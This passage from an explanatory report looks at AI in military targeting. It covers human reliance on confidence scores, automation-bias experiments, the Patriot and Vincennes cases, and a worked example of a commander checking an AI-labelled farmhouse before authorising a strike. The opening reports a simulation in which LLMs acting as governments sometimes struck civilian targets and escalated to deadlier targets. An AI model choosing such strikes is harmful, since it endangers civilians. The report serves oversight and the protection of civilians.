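| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.4 | 16.8 | 14.8 |
| Average casualty value per strike, turns 1 to 4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Average casualty value per strike, turns 10 to 14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

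The casualty values cover only dual-use and civilian strikes. All three models attacked civilian targets in some simulations, and all chose deadlier types of target towards the end. The region where Drinkall set the conflict made little difference. LLaMA-3.1 did worst, but the sample was small. The only statistically clear difference in the number of civilian strikes was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5.

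The models mostly avoided civilian targets. Six countries taking three actions over 14 turns make up to 252 choices per simulation. If it used them all, even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target less than 2 per cent of the time, whereas choosing at random would have produced about 42 civilian strikes per simulation. Still, a staff officer who proposed bombing a hospital even once would cause alarm.

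Drinkall presents the results as a comparison between models, not a prediction of how they would behave in war. He acknowledges that offering so many strikes may have encouraged aggression, and that he had no human players for comparison. The simulation also left out random events and uncertain information. The casualty values reflect the type of target but don't account for population density or the time of day.

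The test also provides little information about proportionality. Deliberately bombing a hospital that is serving only as a hospital is unlawful whatever the advantage, so there is no need to ask whether the harm is excessive. Judging whether the harm from striking one of the dual-use targets is excessive requires knowing what advantage the country expected, which the scoring doesn't record.

Drinkall's tests differ even more from the systems in use. He tested general-purpose models acting as whole governments, with no analyst, lawyer or no-strike list to stop them. He did not test Claude or Grok, the two models linked to Maven in the Iran war. Armed forces may also have adapted their models or limited what they can propose, and newer models could do better or worse.

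The differences between the three models are still a reason for a force to test any model before installing it. To find out how a model weighs civilian harm, testers could give it pairs of cases that differ in only one fact, such as the number of people next door or the importance of the headquarters. They could give the same cases to experienced commanders and legal advisers, and see whether the model's answers change when theirs do.

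## How people respond to a confident recommendation

Testing shows how often a model's output is right, but a strike decision also depends on what people do with that output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. When the adviser is a machine, researchers also speak of automation bias and algorithm aversion. These terms imply that the person errs because they trust or distrust machines more than the evidence justifies.

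Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong output, such as an officer who approves a strike on a block of flats because software labelled it a command post. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the software raised no alarm. If a program searches the no-strike list and finds nothing, an analyst may overlook a clinic plainly visible in the image. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error. An analyst might dismiss a correct warning that the building is now a school because the program gave two false alarms last week.

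Officers who rely on software too much or too little can get civilians killed. Relying on it too much is the greater danger when it recommends a strike, and relying on it too little is the greater danger when it recommends holding fire, so a force can't protect civilians just by telling its officers to trust software less.

### The West Point experiment

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public. Participants judged whether pictured aircraft were friendly or enemy from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds in which they learned the right answers, they classified ten more aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features partly or wholly hidden.

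In most rounds, participants gave a first answer, then received a message with the opinion of an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. In the remaining rounds, they received no advice and their first answer stood. In the message, participants read either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or that the testing and training were still going on. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

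The cadets took part in May 2025. The members of the public had done the same experiment in 2022, as part of a sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. For a fair comparison, the researchers kept only members of the public aged 25 or under who had been to university. They measured reliance on the AI in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
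| --- | --- | --- |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9 per cent | 9.0 per cent |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, when the AI was wrong (statistical estimate) | 8.3 per cent | 18.2 per cent |
| Did not switch to right AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4 per cent | 45.1 per cent |
| Changed their answer when told the adviser was well tested | 8.5 per cent | 11.7 per cent |
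| Changed their answer when told testing was still going on | 4.6 per cent | 11.4 per cent |

The first row appears to include rounds in which the AI was right, so it understates how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. The second row corrects for this. In both rows, the cadets' rate was less than half the public's.

In most of the cadets' rounds in the third row, they had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues count the row as algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups were more likely to discount right advice than to accept wrong advice. But the cadets' 44.4 per cent is 229 rounds out of 516, and the AI was presumably right in only about half of the 516. If all 229 were rejections, the cadets refused right advice nearly nine times in ten, which is unlikely given that they had classified 77 per cent of the practice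 aircraft correctly on their own. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about over-reliance than about under-reliance.

Some of the apparent bias among the public may also have been sensible. Members of the public got 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than tossing a coin, and a person who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. However, practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers controlled for other differences.

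Knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it did not predict this either, which makes the cadets' advantage harder to explain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training helped, but accept that they can't prove it. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the members of the public came from nine countries and took part three years earlier.

### What "well tested" meant to the cadets

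The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the message called the adviser well tested, and whether the adviser was a person or an AI made little difference to them. The public hardly reacted to the description. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of justified confidence, meaning trust that matches a system's accuracy.

Officers should be readier to follow an adviser that really has been well tested. But the researchers randomised the advice, so the adviser described as "well tested" was no more likely to be right than the other one, and the cadets were responding only to the description. The same habit would make them readier to follow a detector that had passed its tests in a desert but was now being used in a town.

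The exact switching rates are also uncertain. The paper's summary tables give overall rates of 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, well above those in the comparison of advisers. Cadets switched less often than the public in both sets of figures.

Participants in this experiment never saw a numerical confidence score such as 0.94, so the results don't show how cadets would react to one. They were students answering a survey for a tiny amount of course credit, with no enemy, no superior waiting for an answer and no lives at risk. Since they could revise an answer only after receiving advice, the experiment couldn't measure errors of omission. The answer was also visible in the picture, whereas an analyst who labels a building as a command post has to infer what people do inside.

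There is less evidence on serving personnel. Kahn and colleagues cite two studies by Paul Lushenko, one of them with Robert Sparrow, which covered American cadets and the wider US military. They summarise the findings as showing that respondents trust AI in theory but hold conservative views about how forces should use and oversee it. These attitudes are reassuring, but they are weak evidence of how an officer would respond to an actual recommendation. In the West Point experiment, for example, attitudes to AI did not predict mistakes.

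### When the screen shows a number

People may not act properly even on a calibrated score. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, showed 150 online workers a program's estimates of the chance of rain and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Different groups saw raw scores, calibrated scores or altered versions of them. A second experiment used loan applications. In both, calibration alone was not enough to align people's decisions with the predictions, and people reported about the same trust in the program whichever version they saw.

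The researchers explain this with prospect theory, from behavioural economics, according to which people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. For a displayed probability p:

**Perceived probability = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)**

The value of γ sets the size of the distortion. With the 0.71 that Nizri and colleagues used for Americans, a score of 0.94 feels like about 0.84, and a 6 per cent chance of error feels like 12 per cent. Decisions followed the predictions most closely when the program altered the numbers it showed to correct for this. The screen would have to show about 0.99 for a commander to react as if to a true 0.94.

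That would be a bad idea in targeting, because staff may write the number in a file or combine it with other probabilities. The experiments also measured how closely people's decisions followed the program, which is not the same as how good the decisions were.

A displayed score can also change how sure people are of themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) describes how people's self-confidence moves towards the confidence an AI displays. Suppose an analyst is right 70 per cent of the time and feels 75 per cent sure that the invented building is a command post. The software shows 0.94, and the analyst now feels 85 per cent sure. The analyst's overconfidence has grown from 5 points to 15 without any new evidence. The same shift would help an analyst who was right 90 per cent of the time but underconfident.

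In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident in their own decisions when the AI was more certain, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Even a small shift matters to a commander who hears that the analyst and the software agree, because the analyst's judgment is not independent of the software's score if the analyst saw the score first.

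Collateral damage estimates may have a similar effect. Dorsey warns of anchoring, in which people's later judgements stay too close to the first figure they see, but doesn't measure how often this happens in targeting. In the invented case, the daytime estimate for the house next door was 1 casualty, rising to 3 if the number of residents tripled. A commander who learns about the extra residents but only adjusts the old figure by instinct might settle on 2. It is safer to ask the analyst to recalculate the estimate.

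### Whether scores improve decisions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of AI help. In one experiment, 100 people solved visual puzzles, most of them with an AI that was right 60 per cent of the time. People without the AI got 24.6 per cent right, while the groups that saw its answer, with or without extra information, got between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent. The group that saw the AI's probability for each option scored highest, but with only 20 people in each group, the differences between the kinds of help could be due to chance. In another experiment, with logic questions, people who saw probabilities did no better than people who saw only the answer.

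Li and Steyvers found a clear benefit from confidence scores that separated right answers from wrong ones, but their participants got feedback after every round. A targeting officer may never learn what was in the building, so the less encouraging results probably apply better to the officer.

Confidence scores might be more useful for sorting cases than for showing to people. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on the puzzles would have been 69.5 per cent instead of 60.5 if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far apart, and otherwise kept the person's answer. This was an after-the-fact analysis of the same participants' answers, so the rule needs a fresh test. In targeting, a force could use such a rule to decide which labels need the most human attention, but it should still verify the others.

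People who review the cases a model is unsure about can still make mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examines 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Showing people the model's two leading answers helped them when the model was right, but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong. Targeting displays that offer a short list, such as "launcher or lorry", may have the same weakness. The pattern did not appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers. For the invented building, one analyst could count the vehicles and another could identify the antennas before either learned that the software had called it a command post.

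### Explanations and first answers

An explanation can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In a small experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people attempted each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent when they saw the answer and stayed at about that level after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

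Explanations did help with the logic questions. People who read the AI's explanation got 72.5 per cent right, compared with 48.5 per cent for people who saw only its answer and 60 per cent for the AI itself. But those who read the explanation still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

The effect of an explanation seems to depend on whether people can check it. A logic question contains all the facts a reader needs to follow the argument and find any flaw. But if a language model writes that a building is a command post because officers meet there every morning, the reader can't check that claim from the sentence alone.

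In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked 363 people to sort emails into fraudulent and legitimate. Some saw only a program's label, while others also saw the detected features behind it, such as time pressure or a request for a reply. When the program was wrong, people who could see the features were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those who saw only the label. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups that had the program's help. A targeting display could similarly list "three antennas, six military lorries" so that an analyst could look for them in the image.

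A better reliance figure can also be misleading. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75 per cent of the time. The share of cases in which people rightly followed or rightly overrode it rose from 61.8 to 66.9 per cent when they saw explanations and separate advice drawn from each type of data. But they had not become better at telling right advice from wrong. They had simply followed the AI more often, as the arithmetic shows:

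**Appropriate reliance = 0.75 × share of right advice followed + 0.25 × share of wrong advice rejected**

Someone who follows 70 per cent of all advice, good or bad, scores 60 per cent. Following 80 per cent raises the score to 65, and following all of it raises the score to 75. In the earlier example of a loose threshold, where only 16 per cent of the flags were right, going from 70 to 80 per cent would lower the score from 36 to 30. A display that leads people to follow more advice improves their decisions only if the software is usually right where they use it.

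A common suggestion is to make people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This could plausibly help, because it forces them to look at the evidence and leaves a record of what they thought. But neither the West Point study nor Cohen and colleagues' 27-person experiment shows whether it does, because both asked everyone for a first answer and had no comparison group that saw the advice first. The practice could also make people stubborn, which would help when they are right and do harm when the AI is right. Cohen and colleagues found that each extra point of initial confidence, on a five-point scale, went with about 42 per cent lower odds of adopting an AI answer that conflicted with the person's own.

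### Patriot and the Vincennes

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery mistook a British Tornado for an anti-radar missile and killed its crew of two. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later said that crews operated the system in a largely automatic way and had been trained to trust the software.

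On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. The US Navy's investigation, however, found that Aegis had recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, while crew members reported that it was descending and sending a military one. On that account, Aegis did not explicitly identify the aircraft as civilian, and the crew misread or disregarded its correct data because they expected an attack.

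More trust in the system's data might have saved the airliner, and less might have saved the Tornado.

### Speed, volume and orders

The Patriot crews were doing what they had been trained to do, so personal bias leaves much of the result unexplained. Kahn and colleagues make the same point about AI. If personnel are following standing procedures when they trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior people who wrote those procedures. They interpret Israel's use of Lavender as reflecting the confidence levels that commanders accepted.

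A high volume of targets can have the same effect without any such instruction. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets overnight, and 20 reviewers have a 12-hour shift to check them. That allows about 14 minutes for each target. If a careful check takes 40 minutes, the reviewers can complete only 360, and they must either leave the other 640 waiting or approve them after a glance.

Suppose also that 50 of the 1,000 targets are wrong, spread evenly through the list, and that a careful check catches 80 per cent of errors while a glance catches 20 per cent. If every target received a careful check, about 10 wrong ones would get through. If 640 received only a glance and the rest a careful check, about 29 would. The result would be the same even if all 20 reviewers were sceptical of the software. Training them to resist automation bias would not help much, whereas more reviewers, a shorter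 list or a later deadline would.

Dorsey argues that this already happens, and that target lists can grow so long that staff under time pressure skip verification entirely. She also expects commanders who repeatedly follow recommendations to lose some of their ability to judge for themselves. Both are arguments about risk rather than measurements. There is firmer evidence that reliability makes people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has just seen 200 correct labels may look less carefully at the next one.

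War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that Western armed forces can't keep their current standard of human oversight while choosing targets at machine speed. It recommends that allied governments redesign oversight and agree which judgements must stay with people before the systems are fully in place. The invented example supports the first claim as long as the number of reviewers stays fixed, though a force can also decide to strike fewer targets.

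A congressional body held a hearing on military AI in Washington on 16 September 2026. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university. None was a serving official, so the hearing mostly presented one side of the argument.

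Hegseth told senators in the spring that people, not AI, make the lethal decisions. Pentagon spokesmen have repeatedly said that the military's use of AI follows the law. According to Lyngaas, the law holds commanders responsible for these decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the targeting process a force may use AI. Gary Corn, a lawyer who once advised the US military's top officer, told Lyngaas that the present approach is like sprinting with scissors.

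Hegseth's statement could be true of every strike in the invented example, because a person approved all 1,000 targets. It doesn't show how long each person had or what they looked at. A force could find out by timing each review and, in exercises, adding known non-targets to the queue. If reviewers approved most of those too, their approval would add little protection.

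## Authorising the strike with both numbers in view

In a second invented case, software labels a farmhouse at the edge of a village as an enemy control post for attack drones, with a confidence score of 0.94. When the force checked similar labels in nearby villages, 170 of 200 were right, or 85 per cent. Observers have seen six people go in. The collateral damage estimate is "5 low", with two civilian casualties expected in the house next door.

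### Eight questions, in order

The commander should start with the identification, because an estimate for a wrongly identified building is of little use.

1. What exactly did the model score? "It's 94 per cent a target" is a bad answer, because the detector didn't score that. It compared one image of the farmhouse with images of known control posts, mainly by the antennas and vehicles.
2. How often were such scores right in conditions like these? Only testing can turn a score into a probability. A bad answer repeats the supplier's accuracy figure or a result from a desert on another continent. Here the staff can name the place and the sample. With 200 labels checked, the true rate is probably between 79 and 89 per cent.
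3. How old are the data? The image and the record of what the building is for may have different dates. "Updated this morning" is a bad answer if somebody only copied an old entry into a new database. The farmhouse image is three hours old, but the last record of who lives there is from two years ago.
4. What independent source confirms it? "Three reports agree" is a bad answer if all three depend on the same image. A different kind of source helps most, because its weaknesses are different. An image can't show what is happening indoors, and an intercepted call shows only what the speaker believes. The commander should also ask what else could explain the evidence, since a phone repair shop might have antennas and visitors too. So far, nothing independent supports the label.
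5. Which level, assumptions and exclusions lie behind the estimate? "It's low" is a bad answer. The commander needs the weapon, the fuze, the time of day and the source of the population figure. The estimate also leaves out secondary explosions, which matters here because a drone team may keep warheads in the barn.
6. What has changed since? "Nobody has reported anything" is a bad answer if nobody was looking. A family may have moved in next door, or the aircraft may have taken off with a larger bomb.
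7. Is there a less harmful option? "We're under the cut-off" is a bad answer, because the duty to minimise harm still applies below it. The force might use a smaller bomb, wait until the neighbours are in the fields, or jam the drones' radio link.
8. What would make me stop? People who have already decided tend to explain away new evidence, so the commander should settle this in advance. "We'll use our judgement" is a bad answer. A better one is that the aircrew will abort if the observer sees a child or a seventh person, and that the observer can speak to them directly. The staff should also know the last moment at which stopping is possible. In 1999, a NATO aircrew attacking a railway bridge in Serbia noticed a passenger train only after releasing the weapon.

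### Putting the two numbers together

The estimate of two casualties assumes that the six people in the farmhouse are enemy fighters. If the label is wrong, suppose all six are civilians and the bomb kills or injures them as well as the two neighbours, making eight casualties. The tests suggest a 15 per cent chance of that:

**Expected civilian casualties = 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 8 = 2.9**

The extra 0.9, which the estimate leaves out, is the chance of a wrong identification multiplied by the number of people inside. It grows quickly if the label is less reliable or more people are in the building.

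| Chance that the label is wrong | People inside | Expected civilian casualties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 per cent | 6 | 2.3 |
| 15 per cent | 6 | 2.9 |
| 30 per cent | 6 | 3.8 |
| 15 per cent | 20 | 5.0 |

So it is worth counting the people inside a target even when everyone believes they are fighters.

The 2.9 is an average of two very different results. On these assumptions, the strike either destroys a control post and causes two civilian casualties, or causes eight and has no military benefit.

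The figure also doesn't determine whether the strike is lawful. The law forbids attacking a family's home however valuable the target would have been, so the commander must resolve the doubt about the farmhouse before judging whether 2.9 casualties would be excessive compared with the damage the drones are doing. A strike on a confirmed control post could have the same average, with all the expected casualties among the neighbours, but there would be no doubt that the target was a military objective.

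Commanders don't need certainty to resolve the doubt, only a reasonable belief after feasible checks. Some chance of error will remain, so the combined figure is still a reason to choose a smaller bomb or keep an observer watching until impact.

### Returning, approving or refusing the request

If a drone can stay over the farmhouse for another hour and nobody is under attack, the commander should send the request back for more checks. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the First Additional Protocol, those who decide on attacks should call for more information even when the doubt is slight, and order further reconnaissance if necessary.

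The commander could ask a signals team to listen for a drone-control link and ask the observers to look for signs of a family. The results could change the odds considerably. "Check again" is a poor instruction because the same analysts may look at the same picture. The detection rates below are invented, and real staff would rarely have such exact figures.

- The team hears a control link. If it would hear one at 80 of 100 real posts but only 4 of 100 other houses, a link is 20 times as likely at a real post. The odds that the label is right rise from 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1, to about 113 to 1. That is a 99 per cent chance.
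- The observers see two children carrying water indoors. If they would see children at half of family homes but at only 1 in 40 control posts, the odds fall to about 0.28 to 1. The chance that the label is right is now 22 per cent.
- The observers see no children and the signals team can't get into range. The chance rises only from 85 to 92 per cent, because half of all family homes would have looked the same during that hour.

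The first calculation works only if the signal is separate evidence. If the detector mistook a phone company's antenna for military equipment, the team might be hearing that same antenna. The analysts would have to recognise the signal as a drone link, not just detect a transmission.

If they do, and nobody sees signs of a family, the commander has good grounds to treat the farmhouse as a military objective. The commander then weighs the two expected casualties next door against the advantage of destroying the post. Suppose the post's drones have been hitting the only supply road, the neighbours leave for the fields at nine, and the post will probably still be there after they go. The commander could then approve dropping a small bomb after nine, with the abort conditions already agreed. The approval should expire, perhaps at noon, so that nobody uses it the next day, when different people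 may be in the house.

If the observers see the children, the commander should refuse. The farmhouse could still be a military objective, since the drone team might have taken over one room of a family's home. But the estimate would no longer apply, because it leaves out the civilians inside, and the staff would have to start again.

A commander can also refuse to strike a correctly identified target. Jamming might stop the drones without hurting anyone, or the enemy might have a second post that could take over within minutes.

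### Letting the score decide how much people check

Few commanders could ask all eight questions about every target in a large war. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, written at the US Army War College, expect thousands of targets a day, with detections waiting for analysts while the enemy moves or fires. They propose a program that decides how many steps people must verify for each target.

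The program has two inputs, the model's confidence and the risk tolerance that the commander sets with a dial. Each can be low, moderate or high, and the program has a rule for each of the nine combinations. Human checking is greatest when both inputs are low and least when both are high. The design uses fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to two classes, so that treatment does not change suddenly when a score crosses a threshold.

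In the paper's example, a confidence of 66 counts as half moderate and half high, and a tolerance of 33 as half low and half moderate. Four rules therefore apply, with equal weight. Minimum checking has a value of 0, moderate checking 0.5 and maximum checking 1. If one rule requires minimum checking, two require moderate and one requires maximum, the average is 0.5. The program then chooses moderate checking, as it does for any result between 0.25 and 0.75.

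A person always makes the final decision to fire, but the amount of checking before that decision varies. With maximum checking, people verify the output of every step. With moderate checking, software continues unless the model's confidence or the assessed risk of unintended harm fails a strict test. With minimum checking, software does everything before the final decision.

The idea has merit because analysts with limited time should spend more of it on doubtful cases. Lowrance and colleagues also want analysts to search some images without prompts from the software, to find targets it missed. But the paper describes a design and leaves experiments to future work.

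The program depends on calibration because Lowrance and colleagues treat a detector's softmax scores as probabilities, and the scores may not match how often the detector is right. Suppose 400 detections score about 0.95 and pass with minimum checking. The commander expects about 20 to be wrong. If labels at that score are right only 78 per cent of the time, about 88 are wrong, and the officer who gives final authorisation is the first person to examine any of them. Unfamiliar objects and good decoys can also get high scores, so the rule may remove human checks where they matter most.

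A single dial can't express high tolerance for one danger and low tolerance for another. Lowrance and colleagues suggest that a commander might tolerate more risk when the enemy is about to overrun friendly troops, and less in a city full of civilians, but both can be true at once. The design allows for more inputs, so a later version could separate the two tolerances.

Lowrance and colleagues also suggest that a future version could use people's corrections of its past decisions to learn how much checking to require. If tired reviewers approved everything, the program would learn that their checks were unnecessary.

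A safer rule would require a basic set of checks whatever the score, and would use the score only to add more. It would use recently tested error rates instead of raw scores, and require a full check of any home or school and of anything in unfamiliar terrain. It would also send a random sample of high-scoring detections to analysts who couldn't see the scores. If they examined 40 of the 400, they would expect two errors but find about nine, which would give the force good reason to distrust the detector before striking the rest.

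### What to show the commander and what to keep on file

A useful display helps the commander answer the questions without searching for the facts. For the farmhouse, it could replace the entries on the left with those on the right.

| | Less useful | More useful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identification | Drone-control post, 0.94 | Antennas and vehicles resemble a control post; 170 of 200 such labels were right in nearby villages |
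| Age | Updated today | Image three hours old; record of residents two years old |
| Support | Three sources | One image and two reports based on it |
| Estimate | Low | Level 5, two casualties next door; excludes the six people inside and any stored explosives |
| Options | Three aircraft, ranked by arrival time | The same aircraft, plus jamming, waiting and not striking |

The display should show the confidence score for the identification and the collateral damage estimate separately. If a program merged them into one risk colour, a doubtful identification with few civilians nearby could look the same as a certain one with many, though the commander would have to respond differently. The display can include the combined figure of 2.9 as long as its parts appear beside it.

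The written record should let someone who wasn't involved reconstruct what the commander knew. It should include the image and the score as they were at the time, because the database will change. It should also include the model version, the threshold, the estimate worksheet, any evidence against the label, and the names of those who made the identification and the estimate. The commander should add which options the staff considered, why the expected harm was or wasn't excessive, and what would have stopped the strike. After the strike, someone should add what was actually in the building.

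The Pentagon already requires something similar for computer code. Under guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026, teams that use AI to write or test software must record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, and must treat code written by AI as unverified input, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The guidance doesn't cover targeting, but a force could apply both requirements to targets that software recommends.

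Forces should record refusals and returned requests as well as strikes. If the file on the farmhouse disappears when the commander refuses, the testers lose the record of one of the model's mistakes, and its error rate looks lower than it is. Software can fill in most of the record, leaving the commander to write a few sentences explaining the decision.

### What policy requires of the person who approves

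US policy leaves "human judgement" largely undefined. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Lyngaas reported in May 2026 that the directive was still in force and left the meaning of "appropriate" open. The phrase doesn't specify how long an officer should spend on a recommendation or which facts the officer should see first.

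That wording may change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. Anyone relying on the 2023 text should check whether a new version has replaced it. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicts the update could radically change the American approach.

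Under the memorandum, AI systems should "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That is different from requiring human judgement. If a general ordered a system to attack every drone-control post it found, the system could respect the chain of command without anyone judging whether this farmhouse was one. The new directive could include both requirements, and some senior officers are urging caution. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, saying troops must be "very careful" about how they use AI to deliver lethal force.

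The Pentagon also revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026. Only the 2018 edition is public, but Bloomberg reviewed the new one, and NDTV published its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It makes commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing, and for following the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever automated tools they use.

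A new chapter on the future of targeting predicts a move from systems in which a person initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". At present, nobody bombs the farmhouse if the commander is busy with another target, but under monitoring the attack could go ahead unless the commander intervened in time. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a person is always involved in critical operational decisions.

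NATO's guidance is similar. Its doctrine requires staff to validate each target against the law and the rules of engagement, and uses the same five-level method for estimating collateral damage. NATO's 2021 principles for using AI call for appropriate judgement and clear human responsibility, wording that is hardly more precise than the American phrase.

Rules about who may approve a strike are more concrete, but the French and American ones mostly depend on the collateral damage estimate. A junior commander can therefore decide on a strike with a doubtful identification if the estimate is "low". To address this, a force could also refer a strike to a senior officer when the chance of a wrong identification, multiplied by the number of people inside, exceeds a set figure. For the farmhouse, that product is 0.9. Like the cut-off value, this limit would determine only who decides, and the senior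 officer would still have to resolve the doubt.

### Who answers for a mistake

A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility for using an AI tool lawfully lies with "the human operator and the chain of command, not within the software itself". Gokmen (2026), in *Trump signs ‘historic directive’ on AI in National Security Enterprise*, reports that the White House also said the June memorandum would preserve clear lines of accountability. But the accountability provisions in Mondaq's summary concern censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, not mistaken strikes.

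Gary Corn, the former Pentagon lawyer, told Lyngaas that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output behind it. Lyngaas adds that, with or without AI, commanders or their advisers have to know where the intelligence comes from. If the farmhouse turned out to be a family's home, a commander who knew about the 15 per cent error rate and ignored an available drone would find it very hard to defend the decision. If the staff had invented the test results, a commander who relied on them in good faith would have a much better defence, and the staff would have to answer for the false report.

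Responsibility can also lie higher up. General Michael Kurilla, a former head of Central Command, said it had built a system that could attack more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours. One officer approving them all would have about 86 seconds for each target. Central Command can divide the work among many officers, but whoever sets the pace and the number of reviewers also determines how carefully each target can be reviewed.

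Chapa (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, considers a commander who chooses a strike expected to kill ten civilians over one expected to kill 100, and later learns that the figures were reversed. The commander chose correctly on the evidence available, but 90 more people died than if the other strike had gone ahead. Chapa argues that armed forces therefore have a duty to improve the evidence beforehand, by building better systems and training commanders to recognise how those systems fail. A force that neglects this duty bears some of the blame even if the commander bears none.

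Under Article 91 of the First Additional Protocol, a state that is party to a conflict is also responsible for all acts of its armed forces, so it can't avoid liability for a violation by blaming a contractor's program.

### When there is no time for all of this

Checks take time, and the delay can get the force's own soldiers killed. Lowrance and colleagues point out that in a war between large armies, many targets will be weapons that pose an immediate threat. A rocket launcher, for example, may fire before an analyst reaches it in the queue.

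ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that, under a recent American memo on counter-drone equipment, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memo concerns getting equipment to troops and doesn't change the rules for using it. In targeting, a requirement to explain only refusals would make approval the easier choice, so officers should have to explain approvals as well.

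Much of the work doesn't have to wait until a target appears.

| Before the operation | At the moment of approval |
| --- | --- |
| Test the model in similar terrain and set the threshold | Confirm that this image resembles those in the test |
| Record homes, schools, and water and power supplies | Check who is in and around the building now |
| Work out estimates for likely places and several weapons | Check that the weapon and the surroundings still match the estimate |
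| Agree abort conditions and who may call them | Confirm that the observer can reach the aircrew |
| Re-examine old targets on the list | Ask whether striking now would still bring an advantage |

To prepare, commanders need to ask early for information about civilians. Intelligence staff collect what commanders have listed as priorities, and those lists rarely include places civilians use. If nobody asks where the village's families have moved until the farmhouse appears on a screen, staff may not have time to find out.

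Another useful idea in the memo on counter-drone equipment is to reuse earlier test results when the equipment and its use are the same. A force could do this with a detector too, as long as conditions haven't changed since the test.

Now suppose that drones from the farmhouse are attacking a platoon. The commander no longer has an hour to watch the farmhouse, but the 85 per cent test result is on file and the staff have already estimated the collateral damage from a small bomb. The commander could still ask the signals team whether the drones' control link comes from the farmhouse, which might take two minutes. Meanwhile, the platoon could take cover or jam the link.

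If the signal comes from the farmhouse, the commander has much stronger evidence than the score alone. If the team can't tell, the commander must decide based on what is known. The danger to the platoon affects which further checks are feasible, but it doesn't make the label more likely to be right. If jamming would protect the platoon long enough for another look, the commander should jam the drones and look again.
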